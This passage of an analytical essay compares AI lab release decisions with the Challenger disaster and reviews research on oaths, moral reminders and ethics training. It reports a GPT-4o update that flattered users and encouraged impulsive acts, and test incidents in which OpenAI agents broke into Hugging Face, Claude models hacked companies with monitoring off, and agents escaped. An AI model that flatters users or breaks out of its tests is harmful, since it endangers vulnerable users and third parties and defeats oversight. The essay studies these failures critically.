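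The sociologist Diane Vaughan argued in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) that this followed the rules, since a waiver was an official procedure that required technical reasons. Each time engineers found damage, they analysed it, judged that the seal still had a margin of safety, and recorded the damage as an acceptable risk. Everyone gradually came to expect damage that nobody had expected in the original design. Vaughan called this the "normalization of deviance". It resembles the gradual slippage that Tenbrunsel and Messick described, except that people examined each step openly and thought they were being careful.

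The competing explanation is that managers saw the danger and gambled. Boisjoly felt they were under a lot of pressure to launch. When investigators asked Mason about Mulloy's remark that they would not be able to launch until April, Mason replied that it hadn't made much difference to him. Feynman compared flying with damaged O-rings to Russian roulette, in which surviving one turn does not make the next any safer.

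Feynman's comparison also helps explain how people could be sincere but badly wrong. NASA had flown 24 shuttle missions without losing one. If every flight had carried a 4% chance of disaster, the chance of 24 successes in a row would still have been 0.96²⁴, or about 38%. Those successes were therefore weak evidence that the shuttle was safe, and even weaker evidence that it could safely launch in colder weather than ever before. A lab that has released several models without a serious incident could make the same mistake.

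Vaughan's reading fits the years before the launch better than it fits the final evening. The Commission found that Marshall's project managers believed there was ample margin for some erosion, and losing a shuttle would have harmed them far more than waiting a few days for warmer weather. That evening, however, the managers heard a direct warning about conditions outside all their experience, and those who went ahead must have judged the danger small enough to accept. They may have judged it small because they had already accepted so much damage, so both readings can be partly right.

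Jesse Moore and Arnold Aldrich, the senior NASA officials responsible for the Challenger launch, did not know about the six waivers or the engineers' objection. Stanley Reinartz, Marshall's shuttle project manager, had decided not to pass the concern on to Aldrich. The most senior officials were therefore unaware of the danger, project managers judged it worth accepting, and the engineers who raised it were overruled. The Commission thought it highly unlikely that the launch would have gone ahead if the senior officials had known all the facts.

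People at every level could easily pass responsibility to someone else. Hardy deferred to the contractor, and the senior officials relied on reviews in which no one had raised a problem with the boosters. Boisjoly believed managers had the right to decide after hearing an engineer's advice. According to the Online Ethics Center, Bob Ebeling, who had called the first meeting about the cold, did not confront management that night and said ten years later that he should have done more.

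The readiness reviews for the Challenger flight produced several inches of paper, none of which mentioned the O-ring problem. At an AI lab, investigators would look for a similar gap by comparing the testers' own notes and messages with the file sent to those who approved the release. They would also look for a shift in the burden of proof, such as minutes in which a manager asks testers to prove that a model is dangerous, or an approval that cites "no evidence of serious harm" where the lab's safety framework requires evidence that the safeguards work. If the approvers' file states the objection plainly and spells out the possible harm, ethical fading becomes a much less likely explanation for their decision.

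## What the record of frontier AI releases shows

Outsiders rarely see the material that executives read before they approve an AI release. The public relies mostly on documents that companies choose to publish and on staff who talk to reporters, and both companies and staff have reasons to slant their accounts. These sources are still useful because they sometimes record who knew what before a launch, which can't be determined from the outcome alone.

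### A model that flattered its users

In late April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, which had about 500 million weekly users. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the fault arose and why the company launched the update.

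OpenAI makes such updates partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes answers, several "reward signals" score them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. This update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, changed the model's memory, and used fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. Users sometimes prefer agreeable answers, so their ratings probably made the problem worse.

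Before the launch, OpenAI ran automated tests of skills such as maths and coding, and safety tests, mainly for ways a malicious user could cause harm. A bad result on those safety tests could block a launch, but the company used its tests for deception and invented facts more to track progress. Experts also spent time talking to the model, in what staff called "vibe checks". A small number of users then tried it in an A/B test, which compares how people react to two versions.

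The automated tests generally looked good, and the users seemed to like the update. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but they did not identify the problem as sycophancy, and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. No test in the launch process measured sycophancy, although staff had been discussing the risk of it in GPT-4o for some time and OpenAI's researchers were studying related problems, such as users' emotional reliance on the model.

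OpenAI then had to decide whether a few people's subjective impressions justified holding back an update with good results. It launched the update, citing the positive signals from users, and later described the decision as "the wrong call".

Much like Roger Boisjoly on the night before the Challenger launch, the testers sensed a problem but had no numbers to counter the other side's. The A/B test was also poorly suited to detecting this fault, because OpenAI had trained the model partly on users' ratings and then used users' ratings to evaluate it.

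Such an A/B test can add little information about sycophancy, and testers' vague impressions can add far more. Suppose, using invented figures, that one update in ten is seriously sycophantic, and that users like 90% of sound updates and 95% of sycophantic ones. A good A/B result then raises the chance of sycophancy from 10% to about 10.5%. Now suppose testers feel that something is off in 60% of sycophantic updates but only 15% of sound ones. Their unease then multiplies the odds of sycophancy by four, which raises the chance from 10.5% to about 32%.

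OpenAI seems to have partly missed the harm. It decided that users' approval outweighed the testers' unease, but it weighed only the model's odd tone and did not consider the danger of the model encouraging somebody in a mental health crisis. The company wrote afterwards that people's use of ChatGPT for deeply personal advice had not been a primary focus at the time.

This resembles ethical fading more than ignorance, because OpenAI already knew about the risk. Its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, explicitly discouraged sycophancy. But when deciding whether to release the update, the company focused on whether users liked it. A gap between research and product teams could also explain this, since the people who approved the launch may never have taken part in the earlier discussions. There is no direct evidence that competition played a role. OpenAI mentions no competitor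 or deadline in its explanations, although it would have had reasons to leave them out.

In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published a few days earlier, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback, which makes the episode sound like a training error. Only in the longer account did OpenAI disclose that testers had felt uneasy and that it had launched anyway. That admission makes the company look worse, so it is more believable than its description of the missed harm as a "blind spot", which could serve as an excuse.

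OpenAI finished the rollout on a Friday and concluded by Sunday that the model was not behaving as it should. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday. It also promised to add tests for sycophancy, let volunteers try some models before launch, and announce even minor updates with their known limitations. Most importantly, it promised to treat problems such as deception and personality as grounds for blocking a launch, even when the evidence was qualitative and the A/B results looked good. The new tests should make sycophancy harder to overlook, and accepting qualitative evidence should help testers who notice a problem they cannot yet measure. However, OpenAI's account of these promises can't show how it handled the next disagreement.

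OpenAI compressed GPT-4o's safety testing before the model's original launch in May 2024. The following year, The Decoder mentioned reports that the company had significantly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4. The length of the tests doesn't show whether managers lost sight of what the tests were for, decided that speed was worth the risk, or overruled testers who wanted more time.

### OpenAI's clause about careless rivals

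The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* lets the company relax its safeguards in a given area if another developer releases a model with "High" or "Critical" capabilities in that area without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm rigorously that this has happened. It must also announce the change, judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

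Fortune reported that critics singled out this provision. The argument for it is that refusing a dangerous request prevents little harm if the person can get the same help elsewhere, while strict safeguards also turn away legitimate users. The argument against it is that the company with the weakest safeguards ends up setting the standard for the others.

How much the conditions restrain OpenAI depends on how weak the rival's safeguards are. Suppose 100 people want help with a cyberattack, and each tries OpenAI once and then, if refused, tries the rival once. OpenAI's safeguards stop 99% of attempts and the rival's stop 60%. One person succeeds at OpenAI and about 40 of the other 99 succeed at the rival, for a total of about 41. If OpenAI lowered its figure to 61%, still more protective than the rival's, the total would rise to about 63. The clause would not permit this because the increase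 is meaningful.

Now suppose the rival stops only 5%. About 95 people would succeed even with OpenAI's strict safeguards, and about 98 would if OpenAI halved the share it stops to 50%. OpenAI could more easily call that increase negligible, and it would need to stop only slightly more than 5% to stay more protective than the rival. The clause therefore gives OpenAI the most freedom when a rival's safeguards barely work. OpenAI estimates the increase, and its leaders make the final decision.

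Rivals can also influence more routine decisions. Under the framework, OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group is supposed to consider the risk that other companies' models already pose whenever it judges whether safeguards are sufficient. The group is also supposed to keep its recommendations as "non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing severe risks.

People who write down the conditions for accepting more risk must have noticed the risk, so such a clause is evidence of strategic racing within limits rather than ethical fading. But the clause is only a plan, and executives with a launch date to meet could still lose sight of a harm that the framework describes clearly.

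### Anthropic's commitment to pause

Anthropic's first *Responsible Scaling Policy*, published in September 2023, set out "AI Safety Levels", each with safeguards required for sufficiently capable models. According to the original text, quoted by PC Gamer, the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if the company's safety procedures could not keep up. In October 2024, Anthropic described this as a commitment "not to train or deploy models unless we have implemented adequate safeguards".

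In version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on February 24, 2026, Anthropic separated what it would do itself from what it thought the whole industry should do. It recommended that developers make a strong argument that their models will not cause catastrophic harm, but wrote that it could not commit to following the industry recommendations unilaterally.

It now promises to delay development and deployment in two situations. If it has a "highly capable" model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay until it can argue strongly that the catastrophic risk is contained, or no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make that argument, it will delay until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs. It currently defines a highly capable model as one that could compress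 two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one year.

Neither promise covers a close race in which at least one rival is careless. Yet such a race puts the most pressure on a lab to cut corners, and would have made the old commitment hardest to keep.

Anthropic's main reason was a collective action problem. It argued that if careful developers pause while others continue, the careless ones set the pace and the careful ones lose their ability to do safety research. In its announcement, Anthropic also said that test results had been ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of dangerous biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results did not show that the risk was high either. It also cited slow government action and safeguards that one company could not build alone. It wrote that it could have defined the future safety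 levels to be easy to meet, but that this would have undermined the policy's purpose. According to Firstpost, the company also cited "heightened competition" in a statement to Business Insider.

This argument goes further than the claim that a rival would cause much of the harm anyway. In the invented case of the two-week delay, waiting would prevent $100 million of expected harm, or $30 million if a rival would cause 70% of it regardless. Suppose that falling behind would also weaken the lab's influence on safety and so add $40 million of harm. The delay would then make the world $10 million worse off, even if it cost the company nothing. Someone who reasons this way can take ethics seriously and still want to launch. But the conclusion depends on estimates that a company in a race has a motive to exaggerate. Nobody could compare those estimates with a real case either, since the situation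 Anthropic feared had, by its own account, not yet arisen.

An openly argued change of this kind suggests that people thought other considerations outweighed the danger, because they had to describe the danger to explain why they would accept it. Anthropic also added procedures for doing this, which a company that had lost sight of the harm would have little reason to write. It committed to publicly acknowledging when its models pose significant risks in absolute terms, even if its contribution to the overall risk is small. Its board and Long-Term Benefit Trust must also explicitly approve the risk report when a decision to go ahead depends heavily on what rivals are doing.

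The argument could still be a rationalisation, since comparing oneself with somebody worse is one of the forms of moral disengagement that Bandura described. But a person has to notice a harm before looking for an excuse, so this possibility doesn't make it any more likely that the harm went unnoticed. It is unclear from the policy whether staff will keep the harm in mind at later launches, once accepting it has become standard procedure.

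The change followed several smaller ones. In March 2025, Anthropic dropped its commitment to define the tests for each new safety level before developing models at the level below. That May, the month it first put its third safety level into effect, it stopped requiring that level's security to withstand sophisticated insiders. Its published reason was that few employees could steal a model and that the main danger came from large numbers of users. These changes could be gradual slippage or sensible revision. Anthropic also added safeguards and thresholds over the same period and gave a reason for each change, though it based the insider exemption on an argument about likely threats, not a new test result.

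Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely thought it had broken its commitments, and that some concluded no lab's safety promises were worth anything. In Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows*, Max Tegmark, founder of the Future of Life Institute, argues that all the labs gave in to their incentives and that Anthropic was the most striking case because it had talked the most about safety. Tegmark also blames the companies for the race, because they resisted turning their voluntary commitments into law.

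The disagreement is over the purpose of a promise to pause. Anthropic wanted commitments it could realistically keep, and a company that expects to break a promise arguably does better to withdraw it openly. But a promise to pause is most useful when pausing would hurt the company, and Anthropic itself credits the old policy with pushing it to build stronger safeguards. Anthropic replaced the promise with public goals, which it does not treat as hard commitments, and pledged to grade its own progress toward them.

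### Models and training runs held back

In April 2026, two months after it removed the commitment, Anthropic withheld its model Claude Mythos Preview from general release. The restriction alone does not show why the company acted, since a company may also hold a model back because it lacks computing power or wants to keep an advantage. But it shows that Anthropic was still willing to withhold a model after dropping the commitment, and it counts against the idea that a lab under competitive pressure always releases what it has.

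OpenAI left a fuller record of its decisions about Astra, a model it was preparing to release. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra had reached the "Critical" level for cyberattacks. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company slowed Astra's development, expanded its safety tests and paused internal activities that did not meet stricter security requirements. By September 1, OpenAI had more evidence, and its *Path to Astra* (2026) concluded that Astra was its first Critical model. Given suitable tools and access, Astra could discover new vulnerabilities in many well-defended systems and work out how to attack them without step-by-step human guidance.

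Under the April 2025 framework, OpenAI had to halt further development of a Critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards; slowing development would not have been enough. But OpenAI had not yet judged Astra to be Critical in early August, so whether it followed the rule depends on when it specified those safeguards and on any later changes to the framework.

OpenAI also paused some of its training. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gives two main reasons: the evidence about Astra and the July attack in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The company stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI pauses major AI training run over cyber risks*. Its largest planned run remained on hold while smaller ones continued.

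Liu's (刘, 2026) article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周*, describes some of the drawbacks of OpenAI's new monitoring and its two-week pause in frontier model training. OpenAI estimated that the monitoring would use about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitored. Investors were already disappointed that the company's quarterly revenue, $6.7 billion, was well below Anthropic's. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, still expected to release new models soon but warned that the pause would affect later ones.

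Liu also reports the doubts of online commenters. Some pointed out that nobody outside the company could check whether it had finished the safety work. Others suspected marketing, or wondered whether labs would start citing safety to explain training runs that had gone badly. Outsiders could not easily tell whether a run had produced a disappointing model or a dangerous one. Astra provides somewhat better evidence of real concern, because its safeguards also burdened customers. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI warned the safeguards might mistakenly interrupt legitimate work, including tasks unrelated to cybersecurity.

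In these cases, people at OpenAI noticed the danger and made some sacrifice to address it. They also had prompts to look for danger that the GPT-4o team lacked in April 2025. OpenAI had already set a threshold for cyberattacks and tested for it, whereas nobody had set one for flattery. OpenAI's agents had also just attacked a real company. A few cases can't establish a pattern, but labs may pay most attention to harms they have already decided to measure or that have already happened.

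Withholding a model from the public does not remove the risk of using it inside the company. Gioino (2026) reports in *'We can't trust them completely'* that OpenAI intentionally left safeguards off during the test that led to the Hugging Face attack. Anthropic's Claude models were running without the monitoring used on public versions when they hacked three companies during tests. Alan Chan, a researcher at the think tank GovAI, called missing safeguards a possible factor in some of the recent incidents, without specifying which incidents.

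Testers can have a good reason to switch safeguards off, because they can't learn whether a model is able to do dangerous tasks if it refuses them. OpenAI's decision to do so was therefore deliberate, but the people who made it may have thought the agents were too unlikely to escape and attack another company for the risk to matter, or may never have thought of it. Gioino adds that OpenAI disclosed another escape in September and paused training again.

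### What staff told Axios

*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, Axios, November 24, 2026) draws on accounts from more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside the two companies. They described unreleased models that were far more powerful than the public ones and difficult or impossible to control in internal tests. Many employees no longer believed these models could be released safely. Some thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models altogether.

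The sources feared that executives would choose profit over safety, and several employees felt that executives had lost touch with how severe the risks were. Choosing profit over safety means knowingly accepting the danger, but executives who have lost touch may no longer see it. Junior staff may not know which is true of their executives.

OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe," and added that the company might slow down or hold back even at a cost. The spokesperson cited a recent model whose early training Anthropic had delayed to improve security. Six days after the article appeared, Eadicicco reported that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models, though the timing doesn't show that the staff's complaints influenced the pause.

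The sources were anonymous and may not be typical of their colleagues. Their fears were about future releases, so nobody had yet overruled them on the decision they feared most. Their accounts are good evidence that people inside both companies notice the danger, but much weaker evidence of what the executives think.

### Does oversight lose its authority?

*Ethics Suppression in AI Development* (Frimpong, 2026) compares oversight, competitive pressure, and staff's ability to escalate concerns and influence decisions at Google, OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft. Frimpong uses "ethics suppression" to mean that a company keeps its ethics teams and review procedures but they have little effect on its decisions. This differs from ethics washing because the company's commitments may be sincere. Frimpong concludes that all four companies had visible structures for responsible AI, but that these had less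 authority than their prominence suggested and that competition added to the strain.

The GPT-4o update fits this description well. OpenAI launched it despite its expert testers' unease. Astra fits less well, because a threshold in OpenAI's framework led the company to slow down despite heavy commercial pressure.

The study's evidence can't show how common either outcome is. Frimpong relied entirely on public sources, such as company policies and news reports, and was the only person to interpret them. Frimpong acknowledges both limits and notes that the documents don't reveal confidential discussions. Frimpong also selected companies that faced strong competition and already had public controversies over AI ethics or governance. That is a reasonable way to develop a theory, but without companies that faced less competition or had no controversy to compare them with, the study can't show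 that competition weakens oversight.

The evidence for some of the cases is also thin. Two of the main events at Google, the closure of an ethics board in 2019 and the dismissal of the researcher Timnit Gebru in 2020, happened before ChatGPT started the current race. Frimpong cites a news report on the ethics board as evidence of cuts to Google's ethics teams, but according to the report's headline, the board closed because of a protest by employees. For Microsoft, Frimpong found less visible conflict and argues mainly that the company was exposed to pressure, which does not show that it gave in.

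Ethics suppression also combines explanations that call for different remedies, so a company that knows only that oversight had little effect cannot tell which problem to fix. Frimpong's concept includes reviewers who lack the power to challenge a decision, which would mean that executives can overrule them. It also includes schedules too short for proper discussion, which could leave a harm unnoticed, and companies that put speed first, which would mean that they think the gain outweighs the harm.

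Researchers with access to internal records could test the central claim more directly. OpenAI's framework requires it to document its Safety Advisory Group's decisions and reasoning, so researchers could count how often leaders followed the group's advice to delay or restrict a model. If leaders accepted eight of ten such recommendations in quiet months but only four of ten soon after a rival's launch, that would suggest that competition weakens the group's authority. Researchers would also need to check whether the group became less willing to recommend delay, because if it stopped objecting, the records would show no rejected advice even if it had lost influence.

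### The cases compared

| Case | Main evidence | Best-supported explanation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o launch, May 2024 | OpenAI compressed its safety testing | Unclear, since all three explanations fit |
| GPT-4o update, April 2025 | OpenAI describes good metrics, uneasy testers and no test for sycophancy | Users' approval outweighed the testers' unease, while the danger to vulnerable users went largely unnoticed |
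| OpenAI's clause about rivals, April 2025 | OpenAI sets written conditions for relaxing safeguards | Outweighed: strategic racing with limits, though only as a plan |
| Anthropic's removal of its commitment to pause, February 2026 | Anthropic describes the risk and argues that pausing alone could make it worse | Outweighed: openly argued strategic racing |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Anthropic withheld it from general release | No risky general release to explain, and the motive is uncertain |
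| OpenAI test with safeguards off, July 2026 | Gioino reports that OpenAI left them off intentionally | Unclear: a deliberate choice, but the danger of an escape may have gone unnoticed |
| Astra and the training pause, August–September 2026 | OpenAI judged Astra to be Critical, having slowed its development and paused some training | OpenAI noticed the danger and acted on it, after a test result and a real attack |
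| Staff fears, November 2026 | Mills cites more than two dozen anonymous sources | Staff have noticed the danger, but what executives think is unclear |

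## Reminders, oaths, training and reframed questions

OpenAI's staff had discussed sycophancy before the April 2025 update of GPT-4o, yet the danger to vulnerable users played little part in the launch decision. If ethical fading explains such lapses, the easiest remedy is to make people think about the harm just before they decide. Psychologists have tried reminders, signatures, oaths, training and differently worded questions. Removing time pressure is another possible remedy, though experiments on haste have given conflicting results. Many experiments on these remedies measure whether people lie for small sums, so a remedy that works in them may still do little for a team that honestly underestimates a risk.

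### Moral reminders

In *The Dishonesty of Honest People* (2008), Mazar, Amir and Ariely reported that students stopped cheating after they tried to recall the Ten Commandments. Half of the 229 participants first tried to list the Commandments, and the other half tried to list ten books they had read in high school. They then looked for two numbers that add up to exactly 10 in each of 20 grids. Some handed their grids in, while others kept them and only reported a score, so they could cheat. Two participants, drawn at random, would earn $10 for each grid they solved.

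In *Registered Replication Report on Mazar, Amir, and Ariely (2008)*, Verschuere, Meijer and colleagues (2018) repeated the experiment in 25 laboratories, using a protocol the original researchers had approved. The main analysis covers 4,674 students at the 19 laboratories that met the inclusion criteria.

| Average number of grids claimed | Recalled books | Recalled the Commandments |
|---|---|---|
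| 2008, could cheat | 4.22 | 2.77 |
| 2008, could not cheat | 3.06 | 3.12 |
| 2018, could cheat | 3.35 | 3.55 |
| 2018, could not cheat | 3.24 | 3.20 |

In 2008 the reminder seemed to eliminate cheating, with a Cohen's d of 0.48. In 2018 students who could cheat claimed to have solved slightly more grids after the reminder. Verschuere and colleagues put the difference at 0.11 grids (d = −0.04, confidence interval −0.12 to 0.04), giving more weight to laboratories with more precise estimates. The result did not depend on how religious the students were.

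The replication is weak because hardly anyone cheated. Among students who recalled books, those who could cheat claimed only about 0.15 more grids than those who could not, compared with 1.16 in 2008. That left little cheating for a reminder to prevent, so reminders might still help where the temptation is stronger. But nobody should rely on the 2008 result, and the journal that published it added an expression of concern in 2024, according to Retraction Watch's *Procrastination study by Duke’s Dan Ariely retracted* (2026). A frontier lab that opens its launch meetings with a slide of company values has no good evidence that the slide has any effect.

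### Signing at the top of the form

People usually sign a form at the bottom, after filling it in. In *Signing at the Beginning Makes Ethics Salient and Decreases Dishonest Self-reports* (2012), Shu, Mazar, Gino, Ariely and Bazerman proposed moving the signature to the top, so that people would have ethics in mind when deciding whether to answer honestly. This remedy targets only ethical fading, since it leaves the rules and rewards unchanged.

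In the first experiment, 101 people solved puzzles for money and reported their earnings on a tax form. Of those who signed at the bottom, 79% exaggerated their score, compared with 37% of those who signed at the top. In a field experiment, 13,488 customers of a car insurer reported their mileage, and those who signed at the top reported driving about 2,400 miles more than those who signed at the bottom. Higher mileage can mean a higher premium, so the customers who signed at the top looked more honest. Governments in several countries tried moving the signature to the top of their own forms.

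All five researchers later joined two colleagues to retest the finding. *Signing at the beginning versus at the end does not decrease dishonesty* (Kristal, Whillans and colleagues, 2020) reports six studies with 5,794 people, none of which found an effect. One directly replicated the first experiment with 1,235 people, about twelve times as many as the original. Up to 56% of the comparison group in that replication cheated, so a lack of cheating can't explain why it found no effect.

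They also noticed that the two groups in the insurance data differed before the experiment began. The cars of customers in the bottom-signing group had already travelled an average of 75,035 miles, and those in the other group 59,693. With nearly 7,000 people in each group and a standard deviation of about 50,000 miles, random assignment would rarely leave a gap of more than about 1,700 miles, but this gap was over 15,000. Kristal and colleagues suggested that the random assignment might have failed, and posted the data for others to examine.

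In 2021 Data Colada, working with anonymous researchers, published evidence that somebody had fabricated the insurance data. The journal retracted the paper that September. Data Colada's *Data Falsificada (Part 1)* (2023) later reported that somebody else had tampered with the data from the first experiment.

The evidence came from the Excel file, which stores the order in which it calculates its formulas. A formula keeps its place in that order when somebody moves its row. Eight rows were duplicated or out of sequence, and they showed an enormous effect in the predicted direction. Participant 7, for instance, was listed among the people who signed at the bottom, but the stored order placed that row between participants 3 and 10 in the control group, which had not signed. Someone had apparently moved people between groups to produce the result.

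The other researchers got the insurance data from Ariely, who has denied fabricating them. Data Colada ruled out his co-authors but wrote that it did not know for certain who was responsible. Gino was the only author who helped collect and analyse the data for the first experiment, and she denies misconduct. The large replications would have been enough to reject the case for signing at the top even if all the original data had been genuine.

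### How far the fraud reaches

Journals have retracted four of Gino's papers, and *Data Falsificada #5* (November 10, 2026) presented evidence of fraud in a fifth, about extraverted leaders. *Harvard's Gino Report Reveals How A Dataset Was Altered* (Simmons, 2024) compared the published data from one experiment with the file investigators retrieved from Gino's survey account, and showed which answers had changed.

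Harvard revoked Gino's tenure in 2025. In November 2026, a judge ruled for the university on all eight claims in her lawsuit (Chavez, 2026, *Federal Judge Dismisses Former HBS Professor Francesca Gino’s Claims, Averting Trial*). Gino has asked the judge to reconsider one claim, for breach of contract (Chavez and Devine Guzmán, 2026, *Former HBS Professor Francesca Gino Asks Court to Reconsider Ruling*). Ariely had a second paper retracted in September 2026, on deadlines and procrastination. He said the data could not be trusted and that he was not sure how this had happened.

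Many other papers are now impossible to check. In 2009, Lamar Pierce and Gino wrote a paper on whether seeing $7,000 in cash affects cheating. In Many Co-Authors' *Living #132*, Pierce explains that Gino ran all three studies on paper, that nobody kept the sheets, and that the data file for the first study is gone. He says that discarding old paper records was normal and is no sign of fraud. He still finds the effect plausible, but confirming it would take a new experiment.

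A fabricated study also distorts any average that includes it. Suppose ten studies of equal size test a remedy that does nothing. Nine correctly find a d of zero, and a fraudulent one reports 1.0. The average is 0.1, about the same as the real effect of honesty oaths in the best available test. Researchers therefore can't use a meta-analysis of small, old experiments to distinguish a weak remedy from a useless one if even a few of its sources are false.

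These failures don't justify dismissing the whole field. Data Colada caught the fabrications because other researchers had posted the data or handed over their files, and the failed replications of signing first came before anyone had published evidence of fraud. The Ten Commandments result also failed to replicate, which chance findings in small samples could explain. It makes sense to give little weight to a striking result that depends on one small study or on data that only one person handled, and much more to large preregistered experiments whose raw data are public. By that standard, the research on competition by Huber and colleagues deserves substantial weight, while the theory of ethical fading still depends heavily on older experiments that nobody has directly repeated.

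### Oaths

An oath goes further than a reminder because the person has to promise something. *Effectiveness of ex ante honesty oaths in reducing dishonesty depends on content* (Zickfeld, Ścigała and colleagues, 2025) tested 21 oaths in a megastudy, a single large experiment that compares many interventions on the same outcome. The 21,506 participants, from Britain and the United States, earned money by sorting numbers, then reported their earnings and paid a 35% tax on the amount they reported. The tax went to the Red Cross, and there was no penalty for under-reporting.

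Ten oaths significantly increased tax compliance, the share of their true income that people reported, by between 4.5 and 8.5 percentage points. The preprint, *I Solemnly Swear I’m Up To Good* (Zickfeld, Ścigała and colleagues, 2024), gives the result for each wording. These are some of them:

| What the oath added to a plain promise of honesty | Average tax compliance | People who under-reported |
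|---|---|---|
| No oath at all | 82.3% | 31.3% |
| Nothing (the plain promise) | 85.0% | 27.5% |
| That it applied to reporting income from the sorting task | 89.7% | 18.5% |
| That misreporting was forbidden | 89.4% | 21.5% |
| That a dishonest report would take money from the Red Cross | 88.5% | 22.2% |
| That tax avoidance in general hurts schools and hospitals | 84.9% | 26.6% |
| That the person was honest | 84.7% | 27.8% |
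| That the person wanted to earn fellow citizens' trust | 82.7% | 28.8% |

The most successful wordings specified exactly which act the promise covered, or left people less room to pretend that a false report was acceptable. Appeals to character, trust and honour did little. Naming the harm seemed to help when the oath connected it to the report the person was about to make, but a general statement about schools and hospitals did not clearly help. This contrast suggests that a specific victim is harder to ignore than society at large, which is encouraging for efforts to counter fading.

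The differences between wordings are much less certain than the difference between an oath and no oath. After Zickfeld and colleagues corrected for the number of tests, none of the 20 elaborate oaths was significantly better than the plain promise. The researchers' predictions about which oaths would work best were also almost unrelated to the results. A company that writes its own oath should therefore not expect to guess the best wording.

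The oaths in the megastudy had a small average effect (d = 0.09), and the best one reached 0.20. An earlier meta-analysis had found 0.27, which fell to 0.14 after a correction for unpublished failures. Seven studies in *Commitment to honesty oaths decreases dishonesty* found 0.13, so the estimates are now fairly consistent. Ariely and Mazar were among the megastudy's many co-authors, but Zickfeld ran the experiment and the analysis, and the data are public.

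*Can We Commit Future Managers to Honesty?* tested a truth-telling oath on people training for management. The share of dishonest messages fell from 56% to 41%, but the evidence for the overall drop was weak (p = 0.07 on a one-sided test). The oath reduced selfish lies more than lies that also benefited the other player. This matters at a company because an employee who plays down a bad test result may believe the whole team will benefit.

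The tax game was very different from a release meeting. Participants earned 49 pence on average, so the tax at stake was about 17 pence. Each person decided alone, within minutes of taking the oath, and knew the true figure. In a release meeting, billions of dollars and people's careers may depend on the outcome. No one knows the true risk, so a manager can sincerely swear to be honest and still greatly underestimate it. The game also measured deliberate lying, so its results don't show that an oath makes people notice harms they had missed.

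Oaths are more promising for narrow statements of fact. Just before the launch decision, the head of testing could sign a statement that the file contains every failed test from the latest round. That statement is either true or false, and it is specific, as the best oaths were. But US Army officers also sign specific statements, and Wong and Gerras found that signing had become routine after many false signatures. The megastudy tested one oath on one occasion, so it can't show whether an oath would still work at a lab's twentieth launch.

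### Ethics training

Ethics training is meant to work over months or years by changing what people notice. In 2009 Waples and colleagues combined evaluations of 25 business ethics programmes and found that the programmes had a minimal effect on ethical perceptions, behaviour or awareness. Research ethics courses seem to work better. A 2017 meta-analysis by Watts and colleagues covered 66 studies and 10,069 trainees, mostly in the sciences, and found sizeable benefits, with larger gains from more recent courses.

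Those benefits are mainly improvements on tests. Evaluators usually ask trainees what the rules are, or have them reason through a written case where the question reveals that there is an ethical issue. A trainee can do well on such a test and still miss the same issue in a launch meeting, where nobody points it out. Many evaluations also lack a randomly chosen comparison group, so some of the gain may come from taking the same test twice.

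Knowing more about ethics does not reliably make people behave better. Schwitzgebel and Rust surveyed American professors and reported in 2014 that about 60% of ethicists considered it wrong to eat meat regularly, compared with 19% of professors outside philosophy. Yet 37% of the ethicists had eaten meat at their last evening meal, compared with 45% of the non-philosophers, a difference that was not statistically significant. Schwitzgebel and Rust also found little sign that ethicists behaved better in other areas, such as voting or answering students' emails.

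Teaching can change behavior when it focuses on one act. In 2020 Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer published an experiment in which 1,332 students studied the ethics of either eating meat or giving to charity. The students who studied meat read an article, could watch a video, and discussed the subject for 50 minutes. The researchers then examined campus restaurant receipts for 495 of the students. The share of purchases that included meat fell from 52% before the class to 45% afterwards among students who had studied meat, and stayed at 52% in the charity group. A follow-up study also found that students bought less meat after such a class.

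This is good evidence because receipts record what students bought, not what they said they bought. But a student who orders lunch after such a class faces the same choice the class discussed and can easily act on the lesson. A lab's general course on responsible AI would be much further from any release decision. More knowledge alone would probably not have stopped the GPT-4o update. A short session on how that launch went wrong, held shortly before a similar decision, would be closer to the class that worked, though nobody has shown that it would delay a risky release.

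### Comparing options side by side

People judge an option differently when they see an alternative next to it. Hsee showed this in 1996 with two second-hand music dictionaries, one with 10,000 entries and an intact cover, the other with 20,000 entries and a torn cover. People who saw only one dictionary offered an average of $24 if it was the intact one and $20 if it was the torn one. Those who saw both offered $19 for the intact one and $27 for the torn one. People can tell that a torn cover is bad without a comparison, but few know whether 10,000 entries is a lot until they see a dictionary with 20,000.

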